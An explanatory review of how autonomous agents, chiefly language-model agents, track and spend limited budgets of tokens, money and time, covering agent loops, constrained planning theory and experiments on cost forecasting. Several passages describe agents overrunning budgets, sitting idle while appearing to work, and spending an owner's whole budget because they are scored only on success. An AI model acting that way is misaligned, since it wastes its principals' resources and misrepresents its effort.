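# How autonomous agents handle finite budgets of fuel, money, compute and time

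## What a budget is and what an agent must do to keep to one

*ASPIRE* (Derner, Kubalík and Babuška, 2026) describes a software agent that turns measurements from a machine, such as a mobile robot, into equations that predict how the machine behaves. By default, the agent may spend at most one hour and ten US dollars on each attempt, and it decides how to divide them among studying the data, trying out equations and writing up the results. In 30 test runs, each run cost between $0.96 and $3.38.

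An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Its budget is the amount of a resource it may use for a task, such as propellant for a spacecraft, charge for a delivery robot, cash for a trading program, or compute and time for the equation-finding agent. To keep to a budget, the agent must stay under the total and divide the resource among its subgoals, the smaller goals that make up the task. Often it must also hold back a reserve large enough for something it must still be able to do at the end, such as make the trip home.

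### The agent loop

Much of the recent research concerns agents that run on language models. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. The model cannot open a file or place an order on its own, so developers connect it to a program called a harness, which runs outside tools for it and returns the results.

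*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to run an outside program such as a web search or a shell command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the program, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model answers without a tool call.

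Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing software tests. The model runs the tests, and three fail. It reads two files, then makes an edit and reruns the tests, which pass, and writes a one-line report. A cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the run just before the edit, so the money for those turns would have been spent without repairing anything.

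Codex keeps no record of the conversation on the server between requests, so the harness resends the whole history each time. Bolin concedes that the total data sent therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, although caching avoids much of the extra work by reusing the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt. A late tool call can still use more of the budget than an identical early one, because the harness sends more text with it.

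The prompt also cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one request. When the window is nearly full, the harness replaces older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, so the agent may lose a spending limit that the user mentioned only in the opening message.

### Why the model has no clock or meter

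A robot's control software can read a battery gauge, but a language model has only the text in its context, which doesn't include the time or the money spent unless someone adds them. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) says that the model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". For example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre processor, 20 on a consumer one and 8 through an online service, and nothing in the prompt shows which applies. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model could in theory work out how long it had been writing from the number of tokens it had produced, if it knew its own speed and the speed stayed constant. It could not use this method to work out how long a user took to type a message.

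Money is no easier for a model to track. The service sends token counts with each response to the program that made the request, and they reach the model only if the harness passes them on. Some harnesses get the figure too late to do so. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a set of AI research tasks, the benchmark's own harness could compute the cost after every message, whereas Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code returned it only at the end of a whole turn. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, only two of the company's older models automatically receive a running count of tokens left, and that count measures room in the context window.

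Developers have several ways to show an agent how much of its budget it has used, which it cannot otherwise see. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) adds a short block to the prompt at every step, listing the tool calls used and remaining. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) instead provides two meters that the agent can call, one for its model usage and one for time. Agents in ordinary coding harnesses can also look up the time with a tool, and in *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) found timestamps or tool durations in every transcript they examined. A meter that the agent has to call helps only when the agent calls it, and the agent doesn't see what it uses between readings.

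### Internal and external budgets

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's budgets into internal and external. Internal budgets limit the agent's own computation, usually in tokens, while external budgets limit what its actions consume in the world, such as money, fuel, storage or time.

If an agent uses *c*ₜ tokens at step *t*, then after *k* steps it has used *C*ₖ = *c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ tokens. If the whole run takes *T* steps, the agent still needs *R*ₖ = *C*_T − *C*ₖ tokens to finish, and it keeps to a budget of *B* tokens if *C*_T ≤ *B*. At step *k*, a meter can give the exact value of *C*ₖ, but the agent has to estimate *R*ₖ because it depends on steps not yet taken.

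Under an external budget, each step uses several resources, each with its own limit, and easing the pressure on one limit can add to the pressure on another. Lin and colleagues built a warehouse simulation in which the agent has to track dollars, weeks and storage space. Holding more stock raises revenue but fills the warehouse, and drawing on credit brings in cash now but requires repayments later.

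Researchers can separate the two kinds of budget in a simulation. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that write programs to control simulated robots, allows 14 tool calls for every minute that an expert would need. It separately limits simulated robot time to five times the length of a demonstration, or 60 seconds if that is longer. A program that orders ten movements counts as one tool call, but all ten movements use robot time. The model's thinking uses no robot time, though it would count against a real deadline. Money also mixes the two kinds of budget, as in *Agent in a Bottle*, where the usage budget covers both the model calls that power the agent and those that the agent's own programs make.

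It also matters what a budget counts, because an agent could be within its token budget but over its budget in dollars. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a job with an allowance of 100,000 tokens. The model generates 5,000 tokens, reads 2,800 tokens of tool output, generates 4,000 more, reads another 1,200 and writes a report of 6,000. The budget counts each piece of text once, however often the harness resends it, so the model has used 19,000 tokens and has 81,000 left. But the resent history is billed as input on each request, at a discount if it is cached.

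### Advisory and enforced limits

The countdown in Anthropic's task budgets is an advisory limit, meaning one the agent is told about but can exceed. Anthropic calls it "a soft hint, not a hard cap". A user who types "work on this for an hour" also sets an advisory limit.

An enforced limit is one that something outside the agent applies whatever the agent does. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar cap that the company's platform checks before each request to the model. The platform lets a request already under way finish, so a session capped at 50 cents may stop at 53. The session then pauses, and resumes if someone raises the cap. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, under which the controller sets aside the most that the next response could cost and stops if the balance will not cover it.

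What happens to unfinished work also varies. When time or money runs out in ASPIRE, the harness evaluates whatever equations the agent has already delivered. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science test, counts a run that goes over time as a timeout even if a results file exists. An agent therefore benefits from handing in a rough version early in ASPIRE, but in TML-Bench it has to finish before the deadline.

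An enforced cap can keep a run roughly within its budget even if the agent lacks budget awareness, the ability to know what it has spent, estimate what it still needs and act on both. But a run may not have a cap. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the limits on turns and dollars are both off unless the developer sets them. Avilla (2026) writes in *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, that "an unattended agent has no natural stopping point on cost," and gives the examples of research tasks that drift into downloading another hundred pages and coding agents that retry an unreliable test until morning.

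### Resources that refill, grow or run down

A robot can recharge its battery only if it can still reach the charger, and the energy it needs for that trip is its reserve. A mistake that would only delay the robot when it has plenty of charge can mean losing the robot when its charge is below the reserve.

An agent can increase its bank balance through its own actions, so some of its spending is investment. A low balance halfway through is therefore not necessarily a sign of failure. A shop that has just bought its Christmas stock is short of cash but may be doing well. It is hard to tell such a shop from one that is slowly becoming insolvent, and borrowing can hide the difference for a while.

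Propellant and time only run down, so an early mistake limits every later choice. Tokens also run down within a task, but a person can often grant more, so asking for more is a realistic option for a software agent, as it seldom is for a spacecraft. Formal models of spending depend on these differences, which determine how much one more unit is worth.

### Four abilities

Suppose the agent with an hour and ten dollars has used 40 minutes and six dollars, and has three candidate equations left to test. It needs to know those two figures and to predict how long the remaining tests will take, say ten minutes each. The tests would then take 30 minutes and only 20 are left, so it has to change the plan, perhaps by dropping the least promising candidate. If even the shorter plan will not fit, it should hand in what it has or ask for more time before the hour runs out.

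To keep to a budget, an agent needs four separate abilities: knowing what it has spent, predicting what it still needs, changing the plan as the budget shrinks, and stopping or asking in time. Researchers tend to measure only some of them. Lin and colleagues test whether an agent can tell if a task will succeed within its budget, whether it recognises early that a run will fail, and whether it can give a range that contains the amount it will actually still need. All three are predictions, and the second bears directly on when to stop. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask agents to forecast how long a task will take, estimate afterwards how long it took, and work for a requested time.

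An agent can be able to track its budget and still fail to use it well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days and $3,000 of model usage to write a research paper. The agents could check their usage at any time, but they stopped with more than half the money unspent, even though their papers fell short of their own standard.

### Ways to fail

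Five failures recur in the evidence. Each has an everyday counterpart:

- Overrun is spending more than the budget. A family sets aside 600 dollars for groceries and spends 700.
- Underuse is stopping with budget left when more spending would have improved the result. A student leaves an exam an hour early with a question unanswered.
- An agent can spend the reserve on one subgoal. A driver takes a detour to a viewpoint on the petrol meant for the trip home.
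- An agent can notice failure too late. A commuter waits forty minutes for a cancelled bus and only then looks for a taxi.
- An agent can appear to use a budget without working. An employee finishes at three and sits at the desk until five.

Totals alone are not always enough to tell these apart. In ResearchGym, the agents left part of their money unspent, but the developers attributed this to long training runs that took up much of the available time. An agent that has run out of time cannot fairly be blamed for leaving money unspent. A run of exactly one hour may be an hour of work, or ten minutes of work and fifty of sleep, and someone has to read the record of the run to find out which.

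### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish the best way to spend a budget when the costs, odds and value of success are known. It does not show whether any actual agent spends that way, and in practice those quantities are usually guesses.

Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause, because researchers can give the same agent the same task under different limits, but their results hold for the conditions tested. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran each agent once per task and requested duration, with one wording of the instruction, so the effect of the request can't be separated from chance in a single task's result. Lin and colleagues recorded runs without any budget and asked for forecasts separately, which measures prediction cleanly but gives little evidence of whether agents would keep to a budget. Most experiments also use tasks that a program can score.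 Kirgis and colleagues object that this rules out open-ended research. They had experts grade the work instead, which limited them to two papers, too few to show how often an agent goes wrong, though enough to reveal how.

In simulated businesses, spending and earning affect each other over months of simulated time, but the designers invented the customers and prices. Tests with real money avoid that problem, but their results depend partly on luck, which a handful of trading accounts is too few to average out. Robotics research measures consumption under real conditions, including wind and ageing batteries. Much of it uses purpose-built planning software, so it is better evidence about the problem than about how a language model would handle it.

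Official accident investigations can reconstruct, often minute by minute, how a system used up its propellant or capital and why nobody stopped it. Because they take place only after something has gone badly wrong, they can't show how often systems fail. Reports of large software bills can't show this either, and they are usually less well documented, since they tend to come from the customer who received the bill or from a company selling a remedy. Both sources do show that such failures happen outside the laboratory and roughly how large the losses are.

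## When theory says to keep spending and when to stop

Most theory about spending under a limit starts from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position on a map, and picks an action. The action brings a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The goal is to find the policy, or rule for picking actions, with the highest expected total reward.

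Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, adds limits to this model. He considers a controller with several objectives, such as high throughput and short delays, that optimises one of them while keeping the others within bounds. For an agent with a budget *B*, the problem becomes:

maximise E[*r*₁ + … + *r*_T] subject to E[*c*₁ + … + *c*_T] ≤ *B*

Here *r*ₜ and *c*ₜ are the reward and the cost at step *t*, and E stands for the average over many runs.

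### A limit on the average

This constraint limits only average spending across runs. Suppose half of an agent's runs spend nothing and the other half spend 2*B*. The average is *B*, so the agent satisfies the constraint, but it goes over budget in half of its runs.

The best policy under an average spending limit can involve choosing at random. Suppose an agent can either carry out a plan that costs 100 and is worth 200, or do nothing, and its average limit is 50. If it must do the same thing on every run, it can only do nothing, and it earns 0. If it tosses a coin before each run to decide whether to carry out the plan, it spends 50 on average and earns 100. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, works through a similar case in which a random policy does better than every non-random one. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space*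 (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) notes that solutions to such problems are mixtures of two fixed policies.

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested five standard training methods on simulated robots, with a budget of 25 units of safety cost per run. In the navigation tasks, a robot incurs cost at each step on which it breaks a safety rule. On the one task where they compared all five methods, only one kept its average within budget, at 19 units, but the worst tenth of its runs averaged 139. These costs measure unsafe behaviour, not fuel or money, but an average within budget can hide large overruns for any resource.

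### A limit on every run

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) argues that a limit on a resource that can run out should hold in every run and at every moment, because "a car cannot run on expected or future gas." Checking the limit at every moment matters when the resource can be refilled. If refuelling is subtracted from fuel used, a route with a petrol station at the end may have an acceptable total even though the car would run out of fuel halfway.

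An agent has to know how much it has already spent to spend well under such a limit. McMahan and Zhu prove that a policy without this information can be arbitrarily worse than the best one, because it must either avoid every action that might use too much of the budget or risk an overrun. Planning for a smaller average budget as a safety margin can also give arbitrarily poor results.

The usual remedy is to make the remaining budget part of the state. If *b*ₜ is what remains at step *t*, then *b*₁ = *B* and *b*ₜ₊₁ = *b*ₜ − *c*ₜ. Two robots at the same spot with 5 and 50 units left are now in different states, so one policy can send the first home and let the second carry on. McMahan and Zhu remove every action that could cost more than *b*ₜ and apply ordinary planning methods to the remaining actions. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) leaves the actions available but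 imposes a penalty at every step after the budget falls below zero. An infinite penalty would enforce the limit in every run, but in practice the method uses a large finite one, which only approximates that guarantee.

A step within budget can still lead to a dead end. For example, a robot may have enough charge to enter a corridor but not to get out of it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore defines a feasible region as the set of combinations of state and remaining budget from which the agent still has an admissible action. Engineers can keep a robot inside such a region with barrier functions, which the section on returning robots explains.

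An agent that has its budget in its state can still exceed that budget on some runs. In the budgeted Markov decision process studied by Carrara and colleagues, the policy takes the budget as an input, so an operator can change the budget after training. The policy also sets the budget for each next step, but the limit still applies to expected cost. In one of their tests, a simulated car could overtake by using the oncoming lane, and the budget was the share of time it could spend there. With a budget of zero, the car still spent about a tenth of its time in that lane, which they think may be due to approximation errors in the learned model.

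Averaging can also return when developers train one agent on many budgets. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that if one constraint pools all the budgets, an agent can exceed the tight ones and compensate by underspending on the generous ones. They use a separate constraint for each budget instead.

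Limits on every run also make planning harder. McMahan and Zhu show that planning under such limits includes, as a special case, the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Each step offers the agent an item whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Planning becomes manageable when costs come in coarse units, such as whole dollars, because the agent has fewer possible totals to consider. With two limits at once, such as money and time, even finding a plan that respects both is NP-hard in general.

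A better formulation also doesn't guarantee a good result in practice. Tetteh and Fleming tested four approaches, including putting the budget in the state, on navigation tasks crowded with hazards. With all four approaches, reward collapsed before the worst runs came within budget. On two tasks in which simulated robots run or hop, other methods brought the worst runs within budget and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the difference depends on whether the agent can reliably produce runs that succeed and use little of the budget.

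### The price of one more unit

Planners often handle a budget by charging the agent for what it uses. They subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the agent maximises

E[reward] − λ(E[cost] − *B*).

The number λ (lambda) is called a Lagrange multiplier. A training program can search for the right λ by raising it while average spending is above *B* and lowering it while average spending is below *B*. The right λ is the resource's shadow price, the extra reward that one more unit of budget would make possible.

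In the coin-toss example, the shadow price is 2. One more unit of average budget would let the agent carry out the 100-unit plan, which is worth 200, in one more run out of every hundred, raising the average value by 2. If the agent had more budget than it could use, the shadow price would be zero, because another unit would change nothing.

With a price λ on each unit of budget, the agent can decide on each action separately, without replanning the whole task every time. It takes an action if the expected gain is larger than λ times the amount of budget the action uses. If it uses the same price for every subgoal, the budget goes where it does the most good. The price can change during a run, rising after a mistake that uses a lot of the budget and falling if a subgoal uses less than expected. Units in the reserve, such as the charge for a robot's trip home, have a very high price.

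A price cannot enforce the budget, though. At a price of 2, the plan worth 200 also costs 200, so the agent is indifferent between carrying it out and doing nothing. It could therefore carry out the plan in every run and spend twice its budget. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives this as the reason that finding the right price does not by itself solve the original problem. Something else has to determine how often the agent chooses the expensive plan.

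### Learning what things cost

An agent on an unfamiliar task often has to spend part of its budget to find out how much each option uses. Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins study this situation in *Bandits with Knapsacks* (2013). In a bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), a player faces several machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the pulls between trying new machines and using the best one so far. In the version with knapsacks, each pull also uses unpredictable amounts of one or more resources, and play stops when the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Time counts as one of the resources.

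Trying things out can do more harm here than in an ordinary bandit problem, because a poor choice wastes a turn and can also use up money or stock that would have allowed many good turns later.

The best plan may also use several options. Suppose an agent has five options, each with its own resource and a supply of 100 units. Each use of an option gives a reward of 1 and consumes one unit of its resource. An agent that sticks to one option earns a total of 100, while one that rotates among all five earns 500.

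One algorithm that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose keeps a weight for each resource and updates it as it goes. In each round, it chooses the option with the most estimated reward per unit of weighted resource use. It estimates reward at the high end of the plausible range and resource use at the low end, so that options it has hardly tried can still be chosen.

They compare this algorithm with an ideal policy that knows all the odds from the start. If the ideal policy earns OPT, there are *m* options and the smallest budget is *B*, the shortfall is at most about

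√(*m* · OPT) + OPT · √(*m*/*B*),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and with units chosen so that one pull uses at most one unit of any resource. Dividing by OPT gives the fraction lost, and the second term becomes √(*m*/*B*). With ten options, that is 0.1 for a budget of 1,000 and 0.01 for a budget of 100,000. For a budget of 20 it is about 0.7, so the formula guarantees very little. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. An agent with a small budget therefore depends heavily on what it knew beforehand.

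McMahan and Zhu object that an agent in this kind of model keeps everything it earned before the budget ran out, so it has no reason to avoid running out. Such a model suits an advertising campaign, which ends when the money is gone, but not a vehicle that still has to get home.

### When further thinking is worth its cost

Thinking uses tokens and time, so an agent also has to decide how long to think. Russell and Wefald, whose work includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treated this as a decision like any other. *Learning to select computations* (2017) reports that they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has a positive value.

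Suppose an agent slightly prefers software package A to package B, and a test that costs $1 could show that B would save $10. If the chance of that result is 20%, the test saves $2 on average, which is more than it costs, so it is worth running. If the chance is 5%, the test saves only 50 cents on average and is not worth running. A test that could not change the choice is worth nothing, even if the agent would learn a lot from it.

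Evaluating every possible sequence of computations takes a lot of computation, so a common shortcut is to check only whether the next one would improve the decision by more than the resources it uses are worth. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that continuing is right whenever this one-step rule favors it. However, the rule can lead an agent to stop too early. For example, an agent may need both a log file and a second test run before it has reason to change its decision, but the rule assigns no value to either one alone. Stopping is certainly right if the rule also favors stopping in every situation the agent could reach from the current one.

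Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Perfect information means knowing in advance how good every option is. If this would be worth $5 and each computation costs 10 cents, the best policy performs at most 50 computations on average. A single run can go on much longer if the evidence happens to stay evenly balanced, so one long run doesn't prove that an agent is managing its budget badly.

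### Answers that are ready at any moment

Anytime algorithms suit agents that don't know exactly when their budget will end, because the quality of the results depends on how much time the algorithms get. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, Zilberstein (1996) recommends them for work such as controlling mobile robots, where computing the best possible answer would take too long or cost too much.

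*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which have an answer whenever they are stopped, from contract algorithms, which must be given their deadline in advance and may have no answer before it. A student who writes a rough essay and keeps improving it has something to hand in if stopped early, while one who plans for exactly three hours and starts writing in the third has no essay if stopped after two.

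A program can turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it repeatedly with longer deadlines, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, and keeping the last finished answer. The worst moment to interrupt is just before a run ends. An interruption just before minute 15 loses the 8-minute run and leaves the answer from the 4-minute run, which used about a quarter of the elapsed time. No schedule on a single processor can improve on this worst-case factor of four. With two processors, the factor falls to about 2.6.

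These results assume that more time never makes the answer worse. A coding agent can break a working program halfway through an edit, so it needs to keep a copy of the last working version if someone may stop it without warning.

### A worked example

Suppose each attempt at a subgoal costs 10 and success is worth 120. Half of these subgoals are solvable, and each attempt at one succeeds with probability 0.3. The other half are impossible, and the agent can't tell which kind it has.

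Each failure makes it more likely that the subgoal is impossible. Imagine 200 subgoals, of which 100 are solvable. After one attempt at each, the agent has solved 30, which leaves 70 solvable ones and 100 impossible ones. If the agent has failed once, the chance that its next attempt succeeds is therefore 0.3 × 70/170, or about 12%. After *k* failures the chance is

0.3 × 0.7^*k* / (0.7^*k* + 1).

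Multiplying this by 120 gives the expected gain from the next attempt. The table compares that gain with the cost at two shadow prices. At a price of 1, the 10 units would be worth 10 if the agent kept them, and at 1.5 they would bring in 15 elsewhere.

| Failures so far | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected gain | Price 1 (cost 10) | Price 1.5 (cost 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 18.0 | Try | Try |
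| 1 | 12.4% | 14.8 | Try | Stop |
| 2 | 9.9% | 11.8 | Try | Stop |
| 3 | 7.7% | 9.2 | Stop | Stop |
| 4 | 5.8% | 7.0 | Stop | Stop |

At a price of 1, the agent should stop after three failures; at a price of 1.5, it should stop after one. Looking beyond the next attempt doesn't change this, because the expected gain only falls with each failure. If the next attempt isn't worth its price, a longer series of attempts won't be worthwhile either.

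If leftover budget has no value, the agent loses nothing by making another attempt. Every attempt has some chance of success, so the agent should keep trying until the budget is gone.

### What an agent scored only on success should do

Suppose the agent has a budget of 100, enough for ten attempts at this one subgoal. If it stops after three failures, it succeeds 33% of the time and spends 26 on average. If it continues until it succeeds or runs out, it succeeds 49% of the time and spends 66 on average. The owner gains 13 on average under the first policy and loses 8 under the second. An agent scored only on success should still choose the second policy and risk exhausting the budget, even though this leaves its owner worse off on average.

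Some researchers set language-model agents goals of this kind. *Budget-Aware Agentic Routing via Boundary-Guided Training* (2026) includes a setting in which the system maximises its success rate under a strict cap, such as 50 cents per task. A success that costs 5 cents counts the same as one that costs 50. Lamb and colleagues train one of their comparison agents on success alone, with no discount for late rewards, so it gets no extra reward for spending less. Developers can add penalties for spending, which the section on training covers.

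Even an agent with no use for leftover budget should not always spend it on one subgoal. Suppose it has ten subgoals like the one in the example and can make ten attempts. If it tries each subgoal once, its expected gain is 10 × 18 = 180. If it spends all ten attempts on the first, its expected gain is at most 58. Spending on the first subgoal has an opportunity cost because the other nine could use the money. The comparison would be different if the task paid only when every subgoal succeeded, since an agent that left the first one unsolved would then earn nothing.

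### Sunk costs and wrong odds

An agent may also commit the sunk-cost error of continuing in order to justify money already spent. After spending 30 on three failed attempts, for example, it might make a fourth so that the 30 isn't wasted. But the 30 is gone whether or not the agent continues, so it should not affect the decision. The three failures should count against continuing, because they are evidence that the subgoal may be impossible. Past spending can still help indirectly. If the 30 paid for a half-built tool that makes the next attempt cheaper or more likely to succeed, that improvement is a good reason to continue.

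An agent can also reason correctly from a wrong belief. If it thinks nine in ten such subgoals are solvable when the true share is half, by the same calculation it stops after nine failures instead of three, and spends up to 90 on a subgoal when it should have spent no more than 30. If it is certain that every subgoal is solvable, it expects to gain 36 from each attempt and never stops.

Someone who sees only ten failed attempts in a row can't tell whether the agent kept going because of how it was scored, the sunk-cost error or a wrong belief about its odds, but an experimenter can test for each. If the agent stops earlier once leftover budget counts towards its score, the scoring was at least part of the cause. To test for the sunk-cost error, the experimenter can vary how much the agent has already spent while keeping the evidence and the remaining budget the same. To test for a wrong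 belief, the experimenter can ask the agent to estimate its odds before each attempt and compare the estimates with how often it succeeds.

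## Experiments on whether agents can predict what a task will cost

To decide sensibly whether to continue a task, an agent needs some idea of whether it can succeed and how much more of its budget that would take. Researchers have tested whether agents can estimate this by asking them for forecasts before or partway through a task and comparing the answers with what the runs used. Most of this work concerns tokens and money. The section on time limits covers forecasts of running time.

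### Asking for a forecast at every step

Lin and colleagues first ran a pilot study in which agents estimated their token use as a single number. The estimates were usually too low, and an agent's initial judgement often differed from its later ones. Lin and colleagues therefore asked agents for a range at every step in BAGEN's main experiment.

An agent first carried out each task without a spending limit while the researchers recorded each step and the resources it used. They then showed the same model the record up to the first step, with a summary of what the run had used so far, and asked whether it could still succeed within a stated budget. The model answered with a lower and upper estimate of the amount still needed, or with "impossible". The researchers repeated this for every later step except the last, and never showed the model the rest of the run or its outcome. Forecasting during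 the live run would have used tokens too, mixing them with the tokens used for the task.

The experiment used four environments:

| Environment | Task | Budget | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Push two boxes onto targets in a grid puzzle | 2,500 tokens | 128 |
| Search-R1 | Answer questions that take several searches | 3,500 tokens | 128 |
| SWE-bench | Fix bugs reported in real software projects | Tokens, set from the median run | 64 |
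| Warehouse | Run an electronics distributor for about five months | Dollars, weeks and storage space | 128 |

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Warehouse, the agent starts with $500,000 and no stock, faces demand based on a real distributor's sales, and waits roughly four to eleven weeks for goods it orders. A business has no natural point of success, so Lin and colleagues gave each recorded run a target for final cash and a limit on each resource, chosen so that half the runs met them.

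The five models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. All ran with little or no extended reasoning and could write at most 800 tokens per reply, so the results may understate what they could do with more reasoning. The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 to 3,000 forecasts for each pairing of model and environment. But its counts by environment run from 85 to 1,280, so the stated sample size looks closer to one model's total across all four environments.

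### Scoring a range

A forecaster could always be right by giving an enormous range, so the score also rewards narrow ones. If the run still needs *R* tokens and the model answers with a range from *L* to *H*, the score is

coverage × max(0, 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R*),

where coverage is 1 if the range contains *R* and 0 if it does not. Suppose the true remaining cost is 1,000 tokens. A range of 900 to 1,200 contains it and is 300 wide, so it scores 0.7. A range of 200 to 900 misses it and scores 0. A range of 500 to 1,500 also scores 0, because it is as wide as the cost itself. The score applies only to runs that succeeded, and an answer of "impossible" for such a run earns nothing.

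Some of the published averages are higher than this formula allows. Gemini's average on Sokoban is 0.313, although only 8.8% of its ranges contained the true cost. The averages may include credit for correct "impossible" answers. The hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contained the true cost, is easier to interpret. The highest was 50%, for Gemini on Warehouse. The best models reached 46% on Sokoban, 44% on SWE-bench and 37% on Search-R1. Qwen's hit rate on Search-R1 was zero.

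Lin and colleagues also checked whether the agents were doing more than simple arithmetic. On Warehouse, they compared the middle of each range the agents predicted with a projection that assumed use would continue at its average rate so far. The agents usually predicted storage use better than this projection, especially early on. For dollars, the projection was often just as good.

### Forecasts that are too low

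The agents underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it in all 20 pairings of model and environment, and at every stage of the runs. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, while the two Claude models' estimates were closest to the actual cost. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overconfidence.

Agents are also overconfident about whether they will succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. The two errors reinforce each other when the budget is limited, because an agent that expects to succeed soon has little reason to stop or ask for a larger budget.

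### Recognising failure late

On runs that eventually failed, the models in BAGEN still rated success as feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left to save.

However, a run that eventually fails might still have been able to succeed at 60%. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models research hard questions on the web and state their confidence at every step. They measured how often a successful run had higher confidence than a failed one, where guessing would score 0.50. Halfway through, the score was no more than 0.60, and it reached 0.85 only at the end. Combining confidence with other signals did not improve the early predictions.

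Their explanation is that agents keep changing search strategy, on average at least eight times per run on one set of questions. Low confidence in a strategy is weak evidence about the final answer if the agent is about to drop that strategy. If this explanation is right, some recognition comes late because the outcome was still undecided earlier, and better self-knowledge would not make it come sooner.

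That can't be the whole explanation for Sokoban, where a box stuck in a corner immediately makes the puzzle unsolvable. Gemini scored 80 out of 100 on Sokoban on a measure that combines how many failures a model caught with how often its warnings were right, while the other four models scored between 16 and 34. The signs of failure were therefore visible in many of Gemini's runs, and the other models probably missed similar signs in theirs.

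Seeing more of a run did not always help either. Gemini's feasibility score on Sokoban was 22 points higher over all steps than at the first step, but Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower.

### Whether better agents forecast better

Lin and colleagues conclude that skill at a task and at forecasting its cost are largely separate, citing a correlation of about 0.35, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But they give this number for three different pairs of measures: task success and hit rate, task success and feasibility judgements, and hit rate and feasibility judgements.

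Recalculating from the paper's results table gives about 0.33 for hit rate and feasibility judgements, which is consistent with the paper, and about 0.44 and 0.45 for the two pairs that involve task success. Those last two figures are based on only 15 pairings, because Warehouse has no success rate. Success at the task and skill at forecasting therefore seem somewhat more closely related than the paper suggests, though there are clear exceptions. On Search-R1, Opus succeeded more often than Sonnet (76% against 71%), but its predicted ranges contained the true cost less often (23% against 37%).

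### What stopping early would save

Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This rule would have stopped 62 of the 169 failed runs by Opus, the most cautious model, and 124 of the 215 by GPT-5.2.

The savings varied by environment, from 42% to 91% on Warehouse, 7% to 51% on SWE-bench, 11% to 48% on Sokoban and at most 19% on Search-R1, where most models finished within a few steps. Warehouse is the least natural case, because the researchers chose the targets that made half of its runs failures. An agent may also find it easier to see that a cash target is out of reach than that a bug fix will never work. The SWE-bench result is more relevant to ordinary use, and no model gave a false alarm in its 512 forecasts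 there, but the result comes from only 18 to 40 failed runs per model.

A single false alarm is enough to end a run that would have succeeded, and the reported rates, 2.2% to 6.6% of forecasts, are probably too low. They are supposed to cover only successful runs, but the totals seem to include failed ones. For Qwen on Sokoban, the total is 1,038 forecasts, although only nine runs succeeded and the average run lasted 11 steps. On Warehouse, GPT-5.2 gave 176 false alarms in 1,279 forecasts, or 14%. Only half of those runs had reachable targets, so the rate among that half was about 28%.

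Lin and colleagues calculated all these savings from recorded runs and did not stop any live agents. A live agent would have to use some of its budget to make forecasts, and doing so might change how it worked. They leave forecasting during a live run to future work.

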